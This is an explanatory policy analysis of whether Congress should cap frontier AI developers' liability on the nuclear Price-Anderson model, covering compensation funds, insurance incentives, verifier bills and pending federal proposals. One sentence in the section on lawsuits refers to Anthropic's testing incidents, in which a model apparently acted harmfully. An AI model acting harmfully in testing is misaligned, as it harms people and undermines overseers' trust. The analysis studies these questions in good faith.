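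The government could lend the missing $53.5 billion and recover it through future taxes on developers. At 4 percent interest, a tax that raised $3 billion a year would repay the loan in about 32 years. If the disaster halved developers' revenue, the tax would raise only $1.5 billion a year, which would not cover the interest. The federal fund for coal miners with black lung disease has had this problem. It depends on a coal tax and has owed the Treasury billions of dollars for decades.

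A fund would therefore need as much money from the industry's pool or the government as a nuclear-style regime would. It could need more, because people who would never have sued would apply. A fund would improve the way victims claim, and Congress could combine it with the pool that nuclear law uses to raise money.

### What lawsuits uncover

Critics of the vaccine and pandemic programs argue that immunity hides wrongdoing. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff can use discovery to demand a company's internal documents and question its employees under oath. Malone News' *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma's COVID Immunity With a Signature*, a partisan article, complains that the pandemic program offers injured people neither discovery nor a jury.

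The objection is serious whatever one thinks of vaccines. In the 1970s, lawsuits uncovered letters in which asbestos executives discussed keeping research on the mineral's dangers quiet. An AI developer's records may matter even more because they could be the only evidence of what a model did, as Anthropic's testing incidents suggest.

Letting victims opt out of the fund would preserve some lawsuits, and a few can be enough to make documents public. But after September 11, none of the death cases against the airlines reached trial. The last family still suing over a death, that of passenger Mark Bavis, settled in 2011. The vaccine program's opt-out is weaker still because *Bruesewitz* bars claims that a vaccine should have been designed differently. If Congress copied that rule for AI, victims could leave the fund but couldn't argue that the developer should have trained its model differently,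 which would be the main question in most cases.

Congress could instead keep the shield but make an exception for willful misconduct. The pandemic law has such an exception, but plaintiffs must prove the misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. If federal drug or health regulators oversee the conduct, plaintiffs generally can't win unless the government has already taken enforcement action against the manufacturer. They also need the company's documents to prove willfulness, but can't demand them until they have described the misconduct in detail. An exception for recklessness, with early access to a model's logs and test results, would be far more useful. It would cover a developer that released a model after its own staff had warned that the safeguards didn't work.

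The better solution is for the fund to pay victims first and then sue the developer. The federal oil spill fund pays claims and then recovers the money from the polluter. The vaccine trust fund can also take over a petitioner's legal claims after paying, but it gets only the claims the petitioner had, and petitioners can't sue over a vaccine's design. An AI law would have to give the fund its own right to sue.

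The fund would have more money and expertise than most victims, and it could publish what it found. But officials might not want to sue a company the government relied on. Congress could reduce that risk by letting victims sue the developer themselves, and keep part of what they recovered, if the fund had not sued within a year. If a developer could not pay what it owed, the fund would bear that loss instead of the victims.

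## Would a cap make developers less careful or speed up the race?

A liability cap could make AI more dangerous by leading developers to take less care or to increase their activity. Economists use "care" to mean how safely a company does something and "activity" to mean how much of it the company does. For a frontier developer, care includes testing its models and guarding them against theft, while activity is how many powerful models it builds and how quickly it releases them.

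### One safety measure under four rules

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safety measure that costs $150 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. The developer is also considering a second model that would earn $300 million a year in profit but add another 1 in 1,000 chance each year of the same disaster. The expected harm from that model is $1 billion a year, more than three times its profit.

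| Rule | Yearly saving from the safety measure | Does the developer buy it? | Yearly cost of the second model's risk | Does the developer build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, and $500 billion to lose | $250 million | Yes | $500 million | No |
| $50 billion cap | $25 million | No | $50 million | Yes |
| $200 billion cap, fully insured at a fair price | $100 million | No | $200 million | Yes |
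| Fee equal to the whole expected loss | $500 million | Yes | $1 billion | No |

Under either cap, this developer takes less care and does more of the dangerous activity. A poorer developer, with $100 billion to lose, could respond differently. It would not buy the safety measure even without a cap, because the measure pays for itself only if the developer has at least $300 billion at stake. The measure would save the poorer developer $50 million a year under ordinary liability and $100 million under the insured $200 billion cap, so if it cost $75 million, the developer would buy it only under the insured cap. The same law can therefore make poorer developers more careful and richer ones less careful.

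The insured figures assume that the insurer notices the safety measure and lowers the premium, and that somebody sells $200 billion of cover. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that private insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. If the government covered the other $180 billion for free, the safety measure would save the developer only $10 million a year.

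A cap also removes the financial reason to limit a disaster whose damage will exceed the cap anyway. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that bankruptcy has the same effect, because a company has no financial reason to prevent further damage once the damage exceeds its assets and insurance. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would keep the $1 trillion disaster to $300 billion. Installing it would reduce the expected liability of a developer with $500 billion to lose by $200 million a year. Under either cap, the developer would save nothing, because it would owe the same amount after a $300 billion disaster as after a $1 trillion one.

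### Is $200 billion enough?

Trout defends an insured cap by arguing that it can put more at stake than a developer would otherwise lose in bankruptcy. This requires a cap well above what the developer could pay. But he also argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. He thinks further liability would hardly change how much they spend on preventing very rare disasters, so a higher cap would only make them build less.

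Trout offers the $200 billion figure as an example and gives no data for it. In the invented case, raising the amount at stake from $200 billion to $300 billion makes the safety measure worth buying. Trout could still be right if developers run out of useful precautions before liability reaches $200 billion. But some precautions are expensive and easy to expand, such as delaying a release for more testing or protecting a model against theft by a foreign government.

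Building less might also not be a bad result. In 2024 Trout wanted to keep premiums affordable because AI might benefit many people besides its developers. By 2025, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, he thought competition had plausibly pushed activity too high. If so, a higher cap would help by slowing developers down, even if it didn't make them more careful.

A $200 billion cap also fails Trout's condition that the cap be well above what the company could pay, at least for the most valuable developers. In early 2025 he put Anthropic's valuation at about $60 billion, but its reported value is now close to $2 trillion, nearly ten times the cap. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were each already worth more than $1 trillion when he surveyed the industry in 2025.

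His defense still has some force, because a company's share value may vanish after an accident. If Anthropic's value fell by 95 percent, it would have about $100 billion left, and victims could recover more under an insured $200 billion cap. This holds only if the value falls by more than 90 percent. Such a fall is plausible for a company that sells little besides access to its models, but less plausible for Alphabet or Microsoft, which have other profitable businesses and own valuable data centers.

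Owners would also have a reason to take care that doesn't depend on liability, because a disaster could destroy the value of their shares. If it would wipe out $2 trillion of shares whatever the law said, halving a 1 in 1,000 annual risk would be worth $1 billion a year to shareholders, so they would want the $150 million safety measure under any cap. A cap therefore weakens care most at a rich company that expects to survive the disaster and keep its other businesses.

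Trout no longer thinks inability to pay is the industry's main problem. He asks readers to imagine OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk having to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and doubts that either would act much differently. This is only an intuition. He also tests companies against a $20 billion loss, the most he thinks insurers could cover, and many companies that could pay that much could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster. But he is probably right that owners who could lose a fortune may still take too little care if they are more afraid of losing to a competitor.

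### The advantage of being first

Friedman argues that the first company to sell a highly capable general-purpose model could gain a disproportionate market share and easier access to capital. A developer that moves staff and computing power from improving its models to making them safer may fall behind a rival that does not. He quotes Musk as saying he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not."

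This pressure may be worst at companies that are losing money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because of either an accident or poor profits. A company that is more worried about an accident may take more care than society would want, while one that is more worried about profits cuts back on care. Studies have found that companies with low profit margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries, which fits the second case. An AI start-up that must show rapid growth before its money runs out is likely to worry more about next year's revenue than about a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

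A cap would reduce the liability a developer could expect from rushing. Suppose two developers, each with $500 billion to lose, could skip three months of safety tests, and each one that did so would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $1 trillion disaster. Without a cap, skipping the tests would add $500 million to a developer's expected liability. With a $50 billion cap, it would add $50 million. If being first were worth $300 million, the cap would make rushing profitable. Because the cap would protect both developers, each would also have more reason to expect the other to rush and less reason to wait.

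But if being first were worth $5 billion, both developers would rush with or without the cap, and even if they had to pay a fee for the whole $1 billion of expected harm. In this example, the $50 billion cap changes the decision only if the advantage is worth between $50 million and $500 million. If skipping the tests were ten times as dangerous, the range would be $500 million to $5 billion. A cap would therefore speed up some releases, but ordinary liability does little to slow a race for a market that investors expect to be worth trillions.

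Developers have raced even without a liability cap. Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70 percent said safety research should be a higher priority. This is fair evidence that competition reduces care, but it can't show how much worse a cap would make the problem.

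A cap would mostly speed up the largest developers, because a start-up with $10 billion to lose would gain nothing from it and would still have to pay for insurance.

### Paying before anything goes wrong

The best reply to the race argument is that compulsory insurance charges developers before a disaster, even if they underestimate the danger. Suppose the founder of the company with $500 billion to lose puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, when it is really 1 in 1,000. Under unlimited liability, the safety measure appears to save the company only $2.5 million a year. An insurer that estimated the risk correctly would cut the premium for $200 billion of cover by $100 million a year if the company adopted the measure. In this example, the insured cap gives a developer more reason to take care than unlimited liability does if the developer underestimates the risk by a factor of more than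 2.5. That advantage disappears if insurers are equally optimistic or cannot tell which developers have taken precautions.

Realistic premiums would do much less to slow the race. At the rates insurers quoted Trout, a developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year for the $2 billion of cover he would require. Anthropic's reported computing commitments average about $52 billion a year, so even the higher premium would be about 0.4 percent of that. A struggling start-up would notice the cost, but it might cut safety staff instead of delaying a release.

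Developers may also expect the government to rescue them, in which case they already behave somewhat as if a cap existed. Economists call this charity hazard. Suppose the developer with $500 billion to lose thinks there is an even chance that the government would pay everything above $50 billion. Its expected loss in a disaster would be $275 billion, and the safety measure would save it $137.5 million a year. That is less than the measure's $150 million cost, so the developer wouldn't buy it even without a legal cap.

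A cap would therefore do less harm, but still some, if developers already expected a rescue. A cap that made the $50 billion limit certain would reduce the saving from $137.5 million to $25 million. A rescue is also far from certain. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the government gave quite limited help to the companies responsible. He notes that an AI disaster could produce a public backlash, which would make a bailout less likely. The government could also pay victims without saving the company's owners, who would still have a reason to be careful.

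Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, writes in RedState that AI companies now asking for regulation may be seeking government-backed protection from lawsuits in return. He points to the protection Congress gave vaccine makers, but concedes that there is "scant evidence" of such a plan for AI.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insured cap protects the public only if insurers' efforts to make developers careful outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

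*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the overall effect is good when companies had too little reason to be careful in the first place and insurers are able and motivated to change that. Trout expects the largest benefit for rare disasters that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers will stop buying a chatbot that makes frequent mistakes, but they have less reason to reject one that slightly raises the risk of a biological attack on strangers. His framework predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

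Studies of pollution fit the prediction fairly well. Trout reports that insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes led companies to pollute more, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce accidents. The most useful study he cites, published by the economist Judson Boomhower in 2019, examined a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. After the rule, small producers had fewer environmental problems and produced less, so both care and activity changed as theory predicts. Most large producers were unaffected, presumably because they could already pay for their damage. For AI, this suggests that compulsory insurance would do more to restrain small developers than trillion-dollar ones, unless the required cover was enormous.

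Research on how insurance affects individuals' behavior is mixed. One study found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. Another found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. In laboratory experiments, insurance made people less careful, but the effect was smaller when the risk was very small, perhaps because they already paid little attention to it. These results suggest that monitoring matters, but they are weak evidence about how a frontier developer would respond, because it is a large company with expert staff.

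Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use it to argue that liability and insurance may not be the best way to make AI safer. They doubt that insurers would price AI cover in a way that rewarded developers for reducing risk. Cyber premiums have depended heavily on easily checked facts, such as a customer's size and industry, and much less on how good its security is. Lawyers provided by insurers have also sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's legal risk but made it harder for the company to prevent the next attack.

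Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts much of this criticism but argues that even crude premiums restrain activity, because a company that deploys more AI pays more. He also says cyber insurers have improved: they now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and they require basic protections such as two-factor authentication. He thinks red-team tests could play a similar role for AI.

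Cyber insurers' profits, which Trout also cites, do not show that insurance made anyone safer, because an insurer can profit from careless customers by charging them enough. The skeptics have the better case on how careful developers would be, at least until someone shows that insured companies suffer fewer attacks than similar uninsured ones. Trout has a good case that premiums could reduce how much developers do, although premiums would have to be much higher than those he was quoted to slow the richest developers.

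Both sides want companies to disclose more, to make it harder for insurers to profit by hiding evidence. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires some disclosure, but it limits penalties to $1 million, as Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). A penalty of that size gives a developer very little financial reason to buy a $150 million safety measure.

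Insurers also care only about losses they might have to pay. According to comments the Institute for Law & AI published on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), insurance probably won't lead companies to bear the costs they create unless companies are liable for them. A cap limits that liability. An insurer with a $2 billion policy has a strong reason to prevent a disaster, but no financial reason to keep a $10 billion disaster from becoming a $1 trillion one. Insurers that exclude AI altogether set no standards for it, which CSIS calls regulating "by withdrawal".

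Terrorism insurance offers better evidence about whether projects go ahead than about how careful firms are. After September 11, insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout writes that major construction projects stalled because lenders often required the insurance. The federal terrorism insurance program made cover available again. This shows that insurance can determine whether projects go ahead, but mainly where lenders insist on it. AI investors have so far supplied record sums without requiring catastrophe cover.

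Evidence from terrorism insurance suggests that free government backing can make insurers less careful. In 2011 Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky compared the American terrorism insurance program with similar ones in other rich countries, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that they found evidence of moral hazard among the American insurers themselves. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a building owner is a terrorist's target, while a developer makes the technology that causes the harm. But the insurer's incentive would be similar. If a federal AI program paid 80 percent of an insurer's losses and charged nothing, the insurer would gain only a fifth as much from preventing a disaster and would have less reason to pay for inspections.

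## What would developers have to accept in return for a cap?

Reactor owners have a liability cap, but they must also hold a federal license, admit inspectors, carry insurance, help pay for one another's accidents and give up several legal defenses after a severe accident. A cap can make a company less careful, so duties like these would have to offset that effect. Frontier developers now have some safety duties under state and European law, but none of those laws requires them to have money available to compensate victims.

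### How the price of the nuclear cap rose

The license was not really part of the bargain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 already barred companies from running a reactor without one, so owners would have needed it even if Congress had never capped their liability. The 1957 Act made insurance a condition of the license. Congress added the waived defenses in 1966, the retrospective premium in 1975 and the single federal claim in 1988. (Owners had reason to like the federal claim, since it spared them from fighting the same case in several states.)

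The 1975 law also renewed the authority to cover new reactors, which was due to expire in 1977. That authority lapsed in 1987, and the 1988 law restored it. Reactor owners wanted both renewals, so Congress could ask for something in return. Congress gave up most of that leverage in 2024 by extending the Act to 2065. If an AI cap expired every ten years, Congress could ask developers for more at each renewal as it learned what the technology could do.

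### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cap

While Duke Power was building nuclear plants in North and South Carolina, 40 people who lived near the sites, a labor union and the Carolina Environmental Study Group challenged the cap in court, according to Quimbee's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc*. No accident had happened, so they had to show that the cap was already hurting them. They argued that the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation, and that Duke would not build them without the Price-Anderson Act.

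The trial judge agreed, finding a substantial likelihood that Duke would neither finish the plants nor run them without the Act. This finding gave the opponents standing to sue, but it also helped the other side because it suggested that the Act was doing what Congress wanted. The judge still struck down the cap in 1977 because he thought it encouraged carelessness, bore no relation to the possible losses, and gave victims nothing adequate in return for their right to sue.

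The Supreme Court reversed him in June 1978. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six justices, and the other three agreed with the result but thought the courts should not have heard the case. *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978) suggests that the ruling may matter less for its result than for what would have followed if the Court had struck the Act down.

Burger called the Act "a reasonably just substitute" for ordinary lawsuits. Victims would have a $560 million fund and Congress's promise of further action, while a lawsuit might exhaust a utility's money early on. He left open whether the Constitution requires any substitute. He also rejected the finding that the cap would encourage carelessness, because it did not change how the government reviewed license applications and the utility would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident.

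An AI cap backed by compulsory insurance and an industry pool would fit this reasoning fairly well. A cap without such funding would be harder to defend, though not necessarily unconstitutional. Burger's answer on safety applies poorly to AI, because American frontier developers face no license review that would continue under a cap, and a model can hurt strangers without damaging the developer's own computers.

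### Punitive damages after *Silkwood*

Federal regulation did not protect nuclear companies from punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. In 1974 plutonium contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma, and she died in a car crash days later. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 for the contamination and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a state jury could not award punitive damages.

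In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected by five votes to four the argument that federal regulation of nuclear safety barred punitive damages under state law. The Price-Anderson Act did not cover the plant at the time, but the majority took the Act's history as evidence that Congress expected state injury law to keep applying alongside federal regulation. The parties settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

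In 1988, Congress barred courts from awarding punitive damages against anyone whose liability the government must pay under an indemnity agreement (42 U.S.C. § 2210(s)). This protects taxpayers, who would otherwise pay the punitive damages of a careless Department of Energy contractor. As worded, the rule does not help the owner of a large commercial reactor, because the federal indemnity no longer pays for accidents there. If Congress sold AI developers an indemnity and copied this rule, even a reckless developer would escape punitive damages. Congress could instead exclude punitive damages from the indemnity and make the developer pay them.

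### What frontier developers already owe

California's 2025 law requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, the main difference between its law and those of California and New York, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to Mondaq.

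The European Union has the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves.

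| Duty | Reactor owners | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Federal license | No American counterpart; New York requires registration, which is not permission |
| Inspection | Government inspectors based at each plant | Private audits in Illinois; the European Commission can evaluate models |
| Incident reports | Within an hour for emergencies | Within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, usually 15 days in California |
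| Orders to stop | The NRC can close a plant | The European Commission can withdraw a model; no comparable American regulator |
| Compulsory liability insurance | $500 million per site | No counterpart |
| Payment for others' accidents | About $158 million per reactor | No counterpart |
| Waived defenses | After an extraordinary nuclear occurrence | No counterpart |
| One federal claim in one court | Yes | No counterpart |

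All four missing duties at the bottom of the table concern compensation. The states and the EU have imposed audits and incident reports without offering a cap, so Congress would make a poor trade by offering a cap in exchange for them. It should ask for compulsory insurance and a shared pool, which developers do not yet have to provide and which victims would need.

### Protection in court for verified models

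Some legislators have offered developers a smaller reward than a cap. An independent verification organization, a private body that the government approves, would check a company's model, and the result would help the company if someone sued. The nonprofit Fathom has lobbied for this approach in several states. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says verification "creates a system of less risk than the industry standard," according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

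California's SB 813 offered certified developers less legal protection as it moved through the legislature. The first draft in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) made certification an affirmative defense, which could have defeated an injured person's claim. A later draft required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 contains neither provision.

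Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This gives developers very little, because American courts generally already let a defendant in a negligence case show that it followed a recognized standard, and then let the jury decide whether that was enough. No developer has to hire a verifier, and the state has until January 1, 2028, to set the requirements for approving one. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a registry of AI auditors.

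Connecticut's pilot program offers a similar benefit with tighter limits. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state approve up to five verifiers for the pilot, which will run from October 2027 to March 2031. A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for the harms that the verifier checked. It cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction.

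Ohio's bill would give developers much more. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a presumption that the defendant is not liable if a licensed verifier had checked the model for the risk that caused the injury. To overcome it, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence of reckless or intentional misconduct, or of a failure in the company's dealings with the verifier, such as hiding a newly discovered danger. The victim would also have to prove that this conduct caused the injury. The bill had two committee hearings in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

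Suppose criminals use a verified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers a serious injury. The developer's staff had carelessly set the threshold for flagging suspicious accounts too high, but they had kept every promise to the verifier.

| | California | Connecticut | Ohio's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in September 2026 | Enacted as a pilot | Introduced |
| What the developer gains | The court may consider the audit | The court may consider the verification | The court must presume it is not liable |
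| Can the patient win by proving carelessness? | Yes | Yes | No |

The Ohio bill could leave this patient worse off than the nuclear cap would. Price-Anderson limits the total that victims share, but each can still collect something. Under the Ohio bill, the patient would get nothing from the developer, however small the claim. The bill also requires no insurance and creates no fund. If the bargain in *Duke Power* is the standard, Ohio would be protecting developers without requiring the money for victims that justified the nuclear cap.

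### Who would choose the verifier?

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) objects that developers would pick the verifiers most likely to pass them. He compares verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. A verifier that depends on repeat business has the same reason to be lenient. Legal protection makes this worse, because a developer would do only what earned the protection and ignore other cheap ways to reduce the danger.

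Supporters reply that the government would license the verifiers and remove any that were too lenient. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, Freedman and Gillian Hadfield, the professor who developed the underlying idea, discuss how to prevent a race to the bottom among verifiers. California lets a developer pay its verifier but forbids payment that depends on the result. Even so, a verifier that fails a model can lose the client.

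Weil answers that spotting a bad verifier would take much of the expertise the government was trying to do without. The Ohio bill partly avoids this difficulty by tying a verifier's license to whether harm has happened, which takes less expertise to judge than a safety test. The attorney general must revoke the license if a model the verifier approved causes a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, but may first give the verifier a chance to fix the problem.

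Revoking a verifier's license after a disaster is a weak threat when disasters are rare. Suppose leniency adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would lose the verifier a license worth $50 million. Its expected loss is $50,000 a year. If a strict report would lose it a client paying $5 million a year, it has a strong reason to be lenient. Revocation would work better against common harms, which would expose a careless verifier within a year or two.

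Weil would give the verifier's job to insurers and make developers buy liability insurance. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who lost money when buildings burned. In the example, an insurer with a $2 billion policy would lose an average of $2 million a year from the same leniency, forty times as much as the verifier. The insurer could also keep a risky client by charging a higher premium, so the developer would pay for the danger.

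He accepts that this fails for the largest catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt has no more to lose than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. A federal draft released in June 2026 would instead protect verifiers from liability, according to IAPP. If verifiers had that protection and their clients had Ohio's, a victim might have nobody to sue.

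### Three positions on a cap

One position is that developers should get a cap only after they are subject to licensing. Congress required licenses for reactors before it capped liability, and Burger relied on that licensing when he dismissed the worry that a cap would make operators careless. Trout's insurance program comes closest to this for AI, since a developer would have to pay a fee and answer a survey before training a large model. It would still differ from nuclear licensing because no official would decide whether the model was safe. To make that decision, regulators would need a standard for safe models, and supporters of private verification doubt that a government could write one and keep it current.

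Another approach would put the cap in a federal law that overrides state rules. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House draft sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined audits and transparency rules with limits on state regulation. The sponsors have sought national rules but have not publicly argued for a cap. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could override the three state laws on frontier developers. But according to a summary of the draft, it would leave common-law remedies in place, so victims could still sue under state law.

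A federal cap would have to go further and limit those claims too, or victims would sue in state court for whatever the cap denied them. Price-Anderson solved this by replacing state claims with a federal one. Even the narrower draft met resistance. Representative Chip Roy, a Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

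Weil wants no cap on liability. *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argues that frontier developers should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. His 2026 essay proposes also requiring them to carry insurance, without giving them legal immunity in return. It suggests that developers could share the cost of a disaster that one of them caused, and that public money could cover losses beyond what insurers can pay. He would also let courts award punitive damages for near misses. If a developer could not afford the premium for a dangerous practice, Weil would regard the pressure to change that practice as an intended effect of the system.

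His proposal shows that Congress could adopt most of the nuclear regime's compensation system without its cap. Developers would probably resist, because they would pay for the insurance and the pool and still face unlimited claims. But they have already invested without a cap, so Congress has less need to offer them one in return for their cooperation than it had with reactor makers.

### What is before Congress

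The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, to advance one part of their draft. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

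Public descriptions of the bill, the leading federal proposal, mention neither a liability cap nor a federal backstop. Weil says that linking its verifiers to insurance would take an amendment, which implies that the bill does not require developers to buy insurance. A less prominent bill could still contain a cap or backstop.

Two Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers immunity from some lawsuits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, provided the developers publish technical information about their models. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers under federal law for defective AI products. Neither bill would set up an industry pool or a public fund for a catastrophe.
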